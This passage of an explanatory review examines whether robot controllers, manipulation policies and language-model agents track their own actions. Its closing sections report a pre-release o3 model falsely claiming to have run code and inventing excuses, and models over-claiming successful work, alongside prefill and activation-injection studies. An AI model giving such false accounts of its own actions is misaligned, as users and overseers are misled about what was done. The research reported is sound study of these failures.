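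The error also isn't specific to other agents. The network never receives a camera image as input, so it always predicts an arm in front of a blue screen. A motionless hand would increase the error, and so would a cup falling because the robot had knocked it over. The method can distinguish how the robot's arm looks from everything else, but to represent authorship the robot would also have to predict how its arm affects other things. Lang and colleagues suggest adding vision to the model's inputs, which would be a first step.

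### Seeing past its own arm

For the second experiment, Lang and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict which pixels the arm would cover. The training images were black and white, with the arm in white. The robot then moved its arm in front of a ball, and the program replaced the pixels that the network predicted the arm would cover.

One version took the replacements from an earlier picture of the scene without the arm. The other used a stored background, B, that it updated at every step:

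$$B_t(x) = \begin{cases} I_t(x) & \text{if the model predicts no arm at } x \\ B_{t-1}(x) & \text{if the model predicts the arm at } x \end{cases}$$

The stored background thus keeps the last view of whatever the arm is hiding. Loci-Looped's percept gate similarly stops using the current frame for a hidden object.

A standard program for detecting circles found the ball in 28 percent of the original frames, 80 percent of the frames with replacements from the earlier picture, and 76 percent of those with the stored background. The 76 percent result is more informative than the 80 percent result because the earlier picture, which the researchers had supplied, showed the ball in its correct place.

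The robot therefore has a limited kind of object permanence. It keeps an image of the ball where the ball was, but the stored background is only pixels, and nothing marks some of them as an object. The ball stayed still in every trial. If it had rolled away behind the arm, the background would still have shown it in its old place. The program uses the robot's own movement only to predict which part of the view to ignore, and has no further use for the command that moved the arm once the arm has moved on.

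### Following things that the robot has covered or carried

When a robot picks up a closed box, it also moves the objects inside, which it can't see. A stored picture of the scene doesn't help the robot track them. *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning* describes a method that uses actions to infer which objects will move together.

Suppose a cone goes behind a large ball that is already hiding a smaller one, and then comes out again. The video alone doesn't show whether the smaller ball is under the cone or still behind the large ball, but knowing that someone placed the cone over the smaller ball settles it. The method then records that the smaller ball is attached to the cone and updates the position of both whenever the cone moves. Attachments can form chains. If a plug is in a case and the case is in a robot's hand, moving the hand moves all three. An opposite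 action, such as taking the plug out, removes the attachment. The designers wrote the list of attaching and detaching actions by hand.

The researchers measured how much the predicted location overlapped with the true one. For carried objects, action information raised the rule-based program's average overlap from 27 to 68 percent. It helped a neural network only when the researchers supplied the exact location of every visible object, raising the network's overlap from 77 to 88 percent. When the network used an ordinary object detector instead, adding action information lowered its overlap from 56 to 51 percent. The detector sometimes missed the covering object, and knowing which object to follow doesn't help if the detector hasn't found it.

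An invisible hand moved the objects in those videos, so the actions weren't the program's own. The researchers also tested the rule-based program on two industrial robot arms, which assembled gearboxes and used a record of their own actions. Each arm carried a camera, and the part it held often blocked the view. With the attachments, the arms completed all six tasks. Without them, a task failed when the detector lost an object. *Improving Object Permanence using Agent Actions and Reasoning* presents this as a qualitative demonstration and gives no success rates.

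These arms used their own past actions to keep track of hidden objects. But like the robot that only updates a key's recorded location, they only needed to store the effect of each action, such as a plug being attached to a case. The arms couldn't recognise a person's actions, so in practice they had better information about their own. That difference came from how they received the information, not from any record of who had acted.

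### A mirror test and a programmed autobiography

Designers can also build in behaviour that would suggest a sense of self in an animal. In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) got a Nao robot to pass the mirror test, in which a subject must notice a mark on its own face and reach for it. One network learned from 800 mirror images to predict how the robot's face would look at a given head angle, so a sticky note on the face caused a large prediction error. A second network, trained on examples in which the researchers positioned the arm by hand, moved the arm towards the note.

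Hoffmann and colleagues openly say that they assumed the robot could identify itself in the mirror, the step that makes the test interesting in animals. Their aim was to work out which processes the test involves. Press reports have been less careful. When an earlier robot used a reflection to locate something in three-dimensional space, several outlets presented this as a step towards self-awareness, and Gizmodo criticised their coverage.

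*The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self* (Pointeau and Dominey, 2017) describes a clearer case of designed self-knowledge, an iCub robot whose memory is a database. Before and after each activity, the robot stores the objects it perceives and their positions, along with a record of the event. If it moves a toy to the left, the record contains the action "put", the agent "iCub", the object "toy" and the destination "left". From November 2012 to May 2016, the robot accumulated 18,838 entries involving 21 agents and 34 objects.

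By comparing the situation before and after each action in these records, the robot learned what the action requires and what it changes. It could then predict the result of its next action, detect when that action had failed, and check whether a person had done what they had announced. After observing legal moves in a puzzle, it derived the rules and passed them to a standard planning program, which solved new versions of the puzzle.

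A Nao robot with the same memory system could answer questions about its past. It gave the date it first learned to repair an electronic card and named a person who was there when it last did so. When asked about the action "hold", it reported 282 occurrences.

This system has own-action memory, and its records distinguish the robot's actions from other agents'. It also links a name to a set of motors, which Perry thought an agent sometimes needs. In a joint task, a plan assigns some actions to "iCub" and others to a person, and the robot carries out the ones with its name. The robot learned what its actions do, but programmers created the field that records who performed them and connected the name to the motors. Pointeau and Dominey say that the system lacks a reflective capability, which would let it reason about itself as the system doing the reasoning.

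### A claim of an emergent "self"

Hoffmann and colleagues distinguish two ways for a robot to identify its body. It can look for what moves when it sends a command, as earlier work on robot self-recognition often did, or for what is always there. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, apply the second idea to the network that controls a robot. They argue that a robot's body is what all its behaviours have in common as it learns one after another, so if part of the network stays stable while the rest changes, that part may represent the body. They call this part a "self" in this minimal sense and don't claim that it is conscious.

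Their main experiment used a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints. It learned to walk, then to "wiggle" (turn on the spot), then to "bob" (hop up and down), and repeated this sequence for 50 cycles. It moved to the next behaviour once its performance levelled off. The controller, a network with two hidden layers of 150 neurons each, kept its weights between behaviours, and only the reward changed. Nothing in the controller's design or rewards referred to a self-model.

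To find the stable part, the researchers gave the networks for different behaviours the same set of sensor readings and recorded the activity of every neuron. Within each layer, they measured how similarly two neurons i and j responded:

$$R_{ij} = \cos(a_i, a_j)$$

Here, *a* is the list of a neuron's activity over all the readings. The researchers linked two neurons if the absolute value of this number was at least 0.7, and treated each connected set of neurons as a subnetwork. They called the largest one the self subnetwork and combined all the others into the task subnetwork.

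They then matched each neuron before a change of behaviour with the most similar available neuron after it, so that every neuron had one partner. A neuron's persistence score is the average of two before-and-after similarities, one for its own activity and one for its relations to the other neurons. A score of 0.8 means the neuron changed by 20 percent.

Neurons in the task subnetwork changed by 16.9 percentage points more on average than those in the self subnetwork, over 916 changes of behaviour in ten training runs. This compares two parts of the same networks, not robots that learned three behaviours with robots that learned one.

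For that comparison, the researchers trained other robots on a single behaviour for the same number of phases. In eight walking-only runs, the largest subnetwork was hardly more persistent than the rest of the network in the first layer and only modestly more so in the second. It stayed very small, whereas with three behaviours it grew to about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. Robots that only wiggled or only bobbed gave similar results. The researchers also found a more persistent subnetwork in a six-legged robot and in a robot arm that learned several sets of manipulation tasks.

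So training on several behaviours seems to produce a large, relatively stable group of neurons. The size of the gap is less certain, because the method may favour large groups. If 80 neurons respond alike, each is easy to match with a similar neuron later, even if the individual neurons have changed. The single-behaviour runs don't rule this out, since their largest groups were small.

### Freezing and damaging the stable part

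Jhunjhunwala and colleagues also tested whether the self subnetwork matters for learning a new behaviour. In one test, they froze the incoming weights of some of its neurons, so that training could not change them, and compared this with freezing the same number of neurons in the task subnetwork. In 594 matched pairs of runs, freezing neurons in the self subnetwork gave better results, with a median advantage of 1.6 percent of the evaluation window.

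In the other test, they damaged up to 40 neurons per layer by resetting their weights to random values of a similar size. Damage to the self subnetwork did more harm in 504 matched pairs, but the median difference was only 0.6 percent.

When the researchers resampled the data many times, the direct comparisons went in the predicted direction in 92.7 percent of samples for freezing and 91.3 percent for damage. In an analysis of ranks, which reduces the influence of differences in reward scale, both figures were above 99 percent. The effects are therefore probably real but small.

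These experiments also don't show what the neurons represent. Freezing neurons that would hardly have changed anyway should do little harm, and damaging neurons that several behaviours use should do more. Both effects would be expected if the neurons encoded any knowledge that the behaviours share, whether or not it concerns the body.

### What else stayed the same

Gravity, friction, the flat ground and the rest of the simulator stayed the same throughout training, as did the robot's body. The three rewards also overlapped, because they all penalised jerky or rapidly changing movements. So the stable neurons could represent how to push against this floor under this gravity without jerking.

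Jhunjhunwala and colleagues kept the simulator's default settings so that nobody could attribute the result to a finely tuned environment. But keeping everything constant makes it impossible to tell which constant the network learned. None of their controls changed the body while keeping the tasks the same. The single-behaviour runs changed the number of tasks but used the same body. The six-legged robot and the arm had different bodies, but each had its own network, trained from scratch, that never had to adapt to a new body.

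A better test would keep the sequence of walking, wiggling and bobbing but change the length of the legs between cycles. If the stable neurons represent the body, they should change with the legs. Other runs would keep the legs the same and change gravity or friction, and neurons that represent only the body should then change much less. The earlier experiments with deformed arms also changed the body, and Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest studying physical damage and changes of body in future work.

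Even a positive result would have little bearing on whether planning leads to a self-model. The controllers were feedforward networks, which turn the current sensor readings directly into motor commands. They had no separate planner, and nobody tested whether their two hidden layers had learned to evaluate sequences of actions. They also had no recurrent memory. The paper doesn't specify whether the sensor readings included the previous command. If they didn't, the only information a controller had about its last action was that action's visible effects. The researchers also built a physical robot, but it only replayed joint angles recorded in simulation, so it didn't test the network in the real world.

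### A body model without a past

If a factory copies a household robot's body model into a new robot of the same make, the new robot can reach accurately into a drawer the first time it moves. If the factory copies the old robot's log of actions instead, the new robot gets a record of things it never did. If a technician fits the old robot with a longer arm, its body model becomes wrong but its log stays correct.

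A robot's body model can contain traces of the past. If the robot bent its forearm on a cupboard door last week and has since updated the model, the model includes the bend, and the robot can plan around it. But a heavy load or a faulty part could have caused the same bend, so the robot can't tell from its body model whether it damaged the arm itself. To tell, it needs some record of what it was doing when the arm bent.

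## Whether robot manipulation policies keep track of what they have done

Many of the most capable robots that handle objects keep no record of their actions, which a robot could use to work out how its arm got bent. They choose each movement from their current sensor readings, and some can fold shirts and build cardboard boxes this way.

### How a vision-language-action model chooses a movement

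These robots run on vision-language-action models. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, so it can relate the words "put the mug in the sink" to a picture of a kitchen. They then train it on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot's arms by remote control. The network learns to output the movements the person made in each situation, a method called imitation learning.

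In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. It receives the current images from two cameras, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. A part of the network called the action expert starts from random numbers and gradually refines them into a short sequence of movements, which covered 20 time steps in these tests. The robot carried out the first 16 steps, then the model started again from new images and kept nothing from the previous round.

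This process doesn't require the model to compare different courses of action, so the model may not plan in the sense used here. But these models carry out long tasks with real objects, so they show how much a robot can do without memory and what memory adds.

Speed is one reason to use only the current images. Images take up most of the computation in these models, and a robot has only a few hundred milliseconds to process them (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026, *MEM*). Another reason is that many tasks don't require memory. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the best models without memory succeed about 97 percent of the time. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave their model a minute of video history, and it did no better than the best of these. The scene usually shows how much of a task is done. If a plate is in the rack, the robot doesn't need to remember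 putting it there, much as Brooks argued.

### When to stop scooping

Suppose someone asks a robot to put three scoops of coffee in a grinder with opaque sides. After each scoop, the arm returns to the same position and the cameras show the same view. A policy that uses only this view has to respond in the same way each time. If it stops with probability p after one scoop, it also stops with probability p after every later one. Its chance of adding exactly n scoops is therefore

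$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If a policy's input doesn't show how many scoops it has made, and it stops after each scoop with probability p, its chance of stopping after exactly n scoops is highest when p = 1/n. For three scoops, the best possible chance is 4/27, or about 15 percent, and for five it is about 8 percent. More training can't raise this limit, because the input still lacks the count. Nayebi's theorem about forgetting covers cases like this.

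A robot could avoid the problem by leaving a trace, like the drawer left slightly open. For example, it could move one of three pegs after each scoop.

Torne and colleagues tested a version with two scoops. Physical Intelligence's π0.6, without memory, succeeded half the time. The formula allows at most 25 percent for two scoops, so the robot's view may have contained a clue, such as the level of the beans. With only ten attempts per task, luck could also explain the difference. In another task, a person put an object in one of four drawers while the robot watched. The same model then opened the correct drawer 25 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

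### Why adding history can make a robot worse

Torne and colleagues note that many earlier researchers tried to help policies keep track by giving them their past observations and actions, and found that their robots got worse. This happens because a policy can learn to copy what it did before, which is known as the copycat problem. It is a form of causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't a reason for it.

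Suppose a demonstration contains ten commands per second and the person takes three seconds to reach for a cup. Of these 30 commands, 29 are nearly the same as the one before. A network that repeats the previous command will be right about 97 percent of the time and get a good training score without using any information about the cup. It will be wrong at the moments that matter most, when the arm has to start, stop or close its gripper.

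In training, the previous command was a good guide to the next one because it came from a person who was looking at the scene. When the robot acts for itself, the previous command comes from the network. If the arm is still, the network predicts that it will stay still, and the robot may never start moving. Ortega and colleagues' self-deluding programs made a similar mistake. Hiding the past commands doesn't necessarily help, because two successive images also show how the arm was moving.

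Some researchers add a training objective to discourage policies from copying their past actions. Torne and colleagues didn't need one, because their model with memory performed as well as the version without it on difficult tasks that don't require memory, such as folding laundry. They attribute this mainly to varied training data, which included demonstrations of different speeds and quality as well as internet videos. In such data, the previous action predicts the next one less reliably. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same model on more uniform data.

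Giving a robot policy its past actions may help little, even when it does no harm. Dai and colleagues added past actions to π0.5's input and tested the model on 16 tasks that require memory. Its average success rate rose only from 17.9 to 19.7 percent. It got better at picking up a cube a given number of times (from 43 to 58 percent) but worse at swinging one back and forth a given number of times (from 36 to 27 percent). A network could count the picks from a long enough list of gripper commands, but it would have to learn to do so.

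### Benchmarks for memory

Those 16 simulated tasks make up RoboMME, which has four groups of four. In three of the tasks in the Counting group, the robot has to keep track of its own completed steps: picking up a cube, putting cubes in a bin, or swinging a cube between two targets. In the fourth, it has to press a button when a moving cube reaches a target for, say, the third time, so it counts events it didn't cause.

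In the Permanence tasks, containers cover coloured cubes, and in two of the tasks the containers then swap places. The robot has to uncover the cube of a particular colour. It didn't hide the cubes itself, so it can succeed without remembering any of its own actions.

Most of the remaining tasks begin with a video. In the Reference tasks, the robot must find an object or place it saw earlier, and in the Imitation tasks it must reproduce a movement. The video contains earlier camera frames with matching joint positions, the same form a robot's own history would take. A policy can therefore do well by using events from the video just as it would use its own past.

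The table gives success rates in percent. It includes two policies that came after the benchmark, one from Yin and colleagues and one from *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

| | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without memory | 28.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | 8.8 | 17.9 |
| π0.5 with past actions | 29.1 | 22.8 | 15.9 | 11.2 | 19.7 |
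| π0.5 with sampled past images (Dai and colleagues) | 65.2 | 25.1 | 36.3 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Dual-stream memory (Wang and colleagues) | 70.8 | 27.8 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 49.2 |
| Full video history (Yin and colleagues) | 91.5 | 96.0 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 88.3 |
| Humans | 88.5 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 90.5 |

The human scores aren't directly comparable, because people only chose the next step from a list and a program carried it out perfectly.

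Dai and colleagues also separated keeping track of steps from keeping track of objects by using the simulator to give the policy the correct instruction for each step. With plain instructions, such as "pick up the green cube", the policy succeeded in 83 percent of Counting trials but only 22 percent of Permanence trials, so a robot can be told the correct next step and still not find a hidden cube. When the instruction also gave the object's position in the image, success on Permanence rose to 93 percent.

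Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RMBench*, tested eight policies on nine simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In one task, Cover Blocks, the robot puts covers over coloured blocks from left to right, then has to uncover the red, green and blue blocks in that order. In others, it has to return a block to where it found it, or try different ways of inserting batteries while remembering which have failed. π0.5 had an average success rate of 10.4 percent across the tasks and never succeeded at Cover Blocks. Their own policy, Mem-0, averaged 42.0 percent and succeeded at Cover Blocks 68 percent of the time. Its success rate on Cover Blocks fell to 5 percent when they removed its record of completed sub-tasks, which consists of a description and a final image for each.

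All eight policies scored zero on Press Button, where the robot has to press two buttons as many times as the displayed digits indicate. A press hardly changes the view, so Mem-0 often failed to detect that it had finished one, which it must do to keep an accurate record of its actions. When the simulator signalled the end of each sub-task, Mem-0 succeeded 14 percent of the time. On the four tasks that require several memories, the same signal raised its average success rate from 28.5 to 45.3 percent.

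Chen and colleagues define how much memory a task requires as the number of past observations that the best policy must retain. Past actions can influence which observations the policy keeps, but the policy doesn't keep the actions themselves. The definition fits these tasks because the cameras record what the robot does. It would not fit a task in which the robot puts a key in one of two drawers while its arm blocks the view.

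LIBERO-Mem has ten simulated tasks, including moving a bowl to a plate a given number of times. In *Memory VAM*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used these tasks to test policies that choose actions using future images predicted by a video generator. Adding memory raised one policy's average success rate from 5 to 42.5 percent. When the bowl had to be moved three times, success rose from 10 to 90 percent. With five moves it rose from 0 to 35 percent, and with seven it stayed at zero.

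### Pictures for seconds, sentences for minutes

Torne and colleagues designed MEM, a memory system for π0.6, on the principle that a robot needs different kinds of information from different times. It needs detailed images from the last few seconds to deal with an object hidden behind its arm, but to follow a recipe it may only need to store that the butter is already out of the fridge.

MEM therefore splits the policy into two levels:

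$$\pi \approx \pi_{LL}(a \mid o_{t-K:t},\, l_{t+1},\, g)\;\pi_{HL}(l_{t+1},\, m_{t+1} \mid o_t,\, m_t,\, g)$$

The high-level policy, π_HL, receives the current observation o, the goal g and a written memory m. It outputs the next sub-task l, such as "pick up the bowl", and an updated memory. The low-level policy, π_LL, turns the sub-task and the last K observations into movements a.

For the short-term memory, every fourth layer of the image network compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames. The network then passes on only its results for the current frame, which now include information from the earlier ones. This keeps the input to the rest of the model as small as it would be without memory. The researchers first trained the model with sequences of six frames spaced a second apart and later extended the span to as much as 54 seconds.

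The long-term memory is a short text, such as "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter." After the robot picks up a bowl, the high-level policy adds that to the text. To produce training examples, the researchers gave a language model a list of the sub-tasks in each recording, each marked as a success or failure, and asked it to summarise whatever was still relevant. The summaries leave out unnecessary detail, so three bowls of different colours become "three bowls".

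Listing every past instruction worked much worse. In most demonstrations, each instruction appears once because the person succeeds at the first attempt. A robot that keeps failing to pick up a bowl repeats the same instruction, producing a list unlike those in training. MEM's written memory avoids this mismatch by leaving out failed attempts.

The policy's short-term memory keeps a record of failed attempts. In one test, a robot had to open a fridge without being able to see which side the hinge was on. The researchers trained it on recordings in which a person tried the wrong side and then the right one, and they kept the failed attempt in the model's memory. The robot learned to change its approach after a failure, while a policy trained on the same corrections without memory tended to repeat its mistake. This is a clear case of a policy remembering its own actions, because what the robot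 did a few seconds ago changes what it does next.

With both memories, the robot could clean a kitchen or collect the ingredients for a recipe, which required remembering things for up to 15 minutes. Removing either memory lowered its performance. The memory doesn't extend beyond a single task, and Torne and colleagues leave memories lasting weeks or months to future work.

### An estimate of progress

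Wang and colleagues' dual-stream policy also has two memories, but neither contains text. One is a recurrent network that compresses the images so far into a single list of 512 numbers. The researchers trained it to predict how far through the task the robot was, measured as

$$\text{progress} = \frac{t-d}{T-d-1}$$

where t is the current time step, d is the step at which the robot starts to act, and T is the total number of steps in the recording. They also trained it to reconstruct features of earlier images with the help of the robot's recorded actions. The other memory stores earlier frames and retrieves those that are relevant to the instruction. To train it, the researchers labelled the moments and parts of the image that mattered.

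On RoboMME, the policy averaged 49.22 percent, compared with 44.51 percent for Dai and colleagues' best policy. The difference was much larger on four tasks with a real robot, where the policy averaged 62.5 percent, compared with 37.5 percent for the one with sampled images. Nearly all of this gain came from tasks that required repeating an action. Success at picking something up three times rose from 27 to 80 percent, and at swinging it twice from 37 to 93 percent. Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

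The measure of progress is the fraction of the recording that has passed, not a count of completed actions, so a clock would predict it fairly well in smooth demonstrations. If the robot drops the object on its second attempt, time keeps passing but the task doesn't advance. The network sees images, so it may detect the failure, but its training target doesn't test whether it does. Its predictions on RoboMME had a mean squared error of 0.034. Always answering "halfway" would give about 0.083, so the network clearly learned something about progress. But its typical error is almost a fifth of the task, or more than half of one pick in a sequence of three.

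The policy did worse with the dual-stream memory when the robot had to follow a hidden object. A person hid something under one of several cups and swapped the cups three times. The success rate was 53 percent with sampled images and 40 percent with the dual-stream memory. The difference is only four attempts in 30, so it may be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement seen with repeated actions. Retrieving a picture of the object going under a cup isn't enough if the cup has since moved. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy needs a way to track identity from frame to frame.

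### Keeping the whole video

Yin and colleagues think such designs fail because they select what to keep before it is clear what the robot will need. Their policy instead keeps a minute of video, sampled at up to two frames per second in their real-robot tests, and processes all of it at every decision. A minute takes up about 2 percent of the input its network can accept. While the robot carries out one set of movements, the model processes the existing video in advance, so each decision takes 0.68 seconds, compared with about 0.65 for a single image.

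The policy averaged 96 percent on RoboMME's Permanence tasks, so it must have averaged at least 92 percent on the two with swaps. To check whether the video made the difference, Yin and colleagues replaced it with other kinds of memory in the same model. The full video gave an overall average of 88.3 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for eight selected frames, 22.6 percent for a compressed summary and 20.6 percent for a small recurrent memory. They built these alternatives themselves, and versions with more memory might have done better. Still, the eight-frame version succeeded in at most 20 percent of trials on each swap task, which supports the idea that following a hidden object requires a record of the events in between.

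They also edited the robot's history while keeping everything else, including the current image, the same. When they masked one completed pick in the video, the policy's description of its current step changed from "the fourth time" to "the third time", and the robot made an extra pick. Masking a stretch of video with no pick had no effect. The policy therefore uses the record of a particular past action to decide what to do.

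In Cover Blocks, researchers took footage from another run, where the red block was under a different cover, and used it to replace the part of the video in which the robot covered the red block. The robot then went to the cover shown in the replacement footage. Nothing like this had occurred in training.

This result also shows that the policy's memory depends little on whose actions it contains. The robot had covered the blocks itself, but it acted on footage of something that hadn't happened in that run. It couldn't check the footage because it stores video from its head camera but no separate record of its commands. When the covering was no longer in the stored video, the policy failed at the task. Its memory of its own actions consists of video of them, so footage of an identical robot would presumably work just as well.

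### Pictures or motor records

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared memory of visual features with memory of proprioception (the robot's internal measurements of its own position and movement) on 15 simulated tasks. The policy succeeded 62.9 percent of the time with visual memory and 42.5 percent with proprioceptive memory, although the latter would seem a more natural record of a robot's own actions. A similar policy with no memory succeeded 42.7 percent of the time. Even on tasks that involved counting repetitions, the success rate was 61.6 percent with visual memory and 31.2 percent with proprioceptive memory.

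Torne and colleagues found that a memory of past joint positions helped when a robot needed to remember its own state, but not when it needed to remember which drawer held an object. A record of the arm's movements shows that the gripper closed, but the robot also needs to know whether it caught anything. These tasks usually depend on the effect of an action, which a camera can record without any information about who caused it.

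None of these tests requires the robot to distinguish its own actions from someone else's. The robot usually acts alone, and when a person hides an object, the robot only has to remember where the object went. MEM's written memory uses the word "I", but the word comes from the language model that wrote the training summaries. A useful test would be to have a person put some of the plates away and see whether the robot still writes "I placed a plate in the cabinet" for those plates.

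### How much of the memory emerged

In all these policies, the designers built in a place to store memories, and they often determined the contents too. Shi and colleagues' policy has a built-in counter that goes up by one whenever the network predicts the end of a stage, which it learned to do from labelled stages. This counter helped most on tasks with repeated actions. MEM's written memory imitates a language model's summaries, and the dual-stream policy learned from labels for progress and relevant frames. Yin and colleagues trained their policy to describe its current step, using descriptions that another model had written for every demonstration.

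Jiang and colleagues used much less guidance. Their policy learns when to stop from demonstrations in which only the last frames show a finished task, so nobody has to label individual repetitions.

The best evidence for emergence comes from a policy by Dai and colleagues that stored past images at regular intervals. They trained it only to reproduce the demonstrated movements, without labels for steps or progress. Its success at swinging a cube the right number of times rose from 36 to 92 percent, and at repeated picking from 43 to 87 percent. The policy must have learned to extract something like a count from the images. But the demonstrations were of tasks that require counting, and the policy improved much less at finding hidden cubes.

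Dai and colleagues also tried recurrent memories, which must learn what to keep as events happen instead of looking back at stored images. These averaged 18 to 22 percent, hardly better than no memory. The researchers think that adding shallow recurrent layers to a finished model made its training unstable, so the result may be weak evidence about recurrent memory in general. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents learned to use a recurrent memory, but with far more practice than RoboMME's 1,600 demonstrations provide.

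## Whether language-model agents know what they themselves have done

Some robots use a language model to decide what to do next and leave the movements to a separate controller. Other language-model agents have no body and write software or run small businesses through a computer. Most of the robot policies with memory store images, but language-model agents keep their history mainly as text.

A language model takes in a text and calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To turn the model into an agent, developers let it write commands, such as "go to the kitchen". The program carries out each command and adds the result to the text, which the model takes as input when it writes the next command.

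### What the record contains

Labels in the agent's transcript usually distinguish the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the results of commands and the model's own output, which is labelled "assistant". If the model wrote "put the key in the left drawer" forty steps ago and the line is still in the transcript, it can affect what the agent does now. The agent therefore has a memory of its own actions, but only because its designers built it in.

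An agent's record of what it has done is often incomplete. A model can process only so much text, so on long tasks the program running it may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer, and developers often remove this from the transcript afterwards. Some agents can keep notes, but a note is the agent's own description of an action, so it can be false from the start, unlike a physical trace such as a drawer left slightly open.

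Ortega and colleagues recommended marking a program's own actions so that it doesn't treat them as evidence. The assistant label is a mark of this kind, but anyone who controls the transcript can put words the model didn't write under it. Researchers call this prefilling, and they use it to test what a model does after such a reply.

A language model cannot detect inserted words that it could easily have written itself. Its internal activity depends only on the text so far, and the draw that selects a token leaves no trace except the token itself. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 60 percent and "right" 40 percent. After the word "right", its activity is the same whether the model sampled the word or a researcher typed it. The model can only estimate how likely it was to write the words, because it lacks the separate signal of its own commands that an efference copy gives an animal.

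*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) distinguishes marking material as one's own from being able to recognise it. In 13 of 25 models with public weights, the internal representations set the model's own message apart from the rest of the conversation. But someone else may have written the text in the model's role, and an internal mark that follows the role would still label that text as the model's own.

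### Reports of actions that never happened

In 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside the chat. When a user asked for a large prime number, it gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. It then attributed the error to a copying mistake.

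Transluce suggested several explanations. Training may have rewarded correct answers without rewarding honest accounts of how the model reached them. The model may also have had a code tool during much of its training and continued to describe using it afterwards. The explanation most relevant here is that the model's earlier reasoning was no longer in the transcript, so when a user asked how it had arrived at a number, it wrote a plausible account instead of stating that the reasoning was unavailable.

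A language model can easily produce such accounts because it learned to write "I" from human text. People who write "I ran it on my laptop" usually did run it. A model trained on many such sentences learns where they belong in a conversation and can write one without any record of a program running. A true report is therefore weak evidence that the model consulted a record, unless the report changes when someone changes the record.

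Models can also be wrong about whether they took actions that are still in the transcript. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 17,835 transcripts of software repairs, other tasks with tools and ordinary chats, some from the model they were testing and others from different models. They asked each model whether it had produced the assistant's messages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did well on the software repairs but was close to chance on the chats, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

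Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini, were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful repairs. A bug in the testing software also put hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for its answers, and removing them changed how often it was right. The models had the messages in their context, so none of these errors comes from forgetting. They can evidently identify what an assistant did more easily than whether they were that assistant.

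### Asking a model whether it meant a word

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more controlled test, which Anthropic first announced in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025). A Claude model received a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically answered that it was an accident.

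The model could have given this answer just by noticing that the word was unrelated to the sentence. To test whether the model's earlier activity affected its answer, Lindsey altered that activity. He recorded the model's activity after the request "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to the model's activity while it processed the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had intended "bread", and it made up reasons for having thought of the word.

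Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To control for the effect of disturbing the model at all, he also added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the right pattern only after the answer, during the question about it, didn't have the same effect. The model could still copy out the sentence, so the added pattern hadn't simply overwritten what the sentence said. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in several other Claude models.

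The answer therefore depends on earlier activity and not only on the visible words, though it is less clear that this activity was an intention. The pattern was added while the model processed the sentence, so the model may have represented the sentence as related to bread and then rated "bread" a reasonable response. Lindsey accepts a range of possibilities between working out the likely answer afresh and consulting a stored plan. In any case, the result resembles what happened when Yin and colleagues replaced a robot's stored video, because both systems relied on a record of the past that they had no independent way to check.

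*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) came closer to isolating a stored plan. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta, requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The model tends to settle on a topic before it writes the first word. The researchers started its answer with "Haggis is" and then had it report whether someone else had written that beginning.

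Next, they replaced the stored activity for the user's request with the activity produced by a request to describe haggis. Before the replacement, the probability that the model would report a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, a mismatched replacement could also make it report a prefill that had never happened, for all eight topics tested.

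The replacement had this effect even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its answer. The model thus seems to compare the answer with its earlier plan only when it is about to give a verdict, rather than relying on a mark it attached to the words as it wrote them. This is strong evidence about the cause of the verdict, but it comes from one model and a few simple prompts.

### How often models notice

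Wang and colleagues measured how often models detect inserted text that isn't especially strange. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as part of the model's reasoning, the first 25 or so words of its answer, or a complete earlier reply.

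When asked, Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 percent of these insertions, depending on the type. It never disowned text it had written. Correctly classifying 35 percent of inserted texts and all genuine ones gives an average accuracy of 67.5 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With more explicit prompting, Opus 4.5 detected up to 95 percent of insertions in its reasoning, so the low figures partly reflect how the researchers asked. Warnings about possible insertions also made models disown more of their own text.

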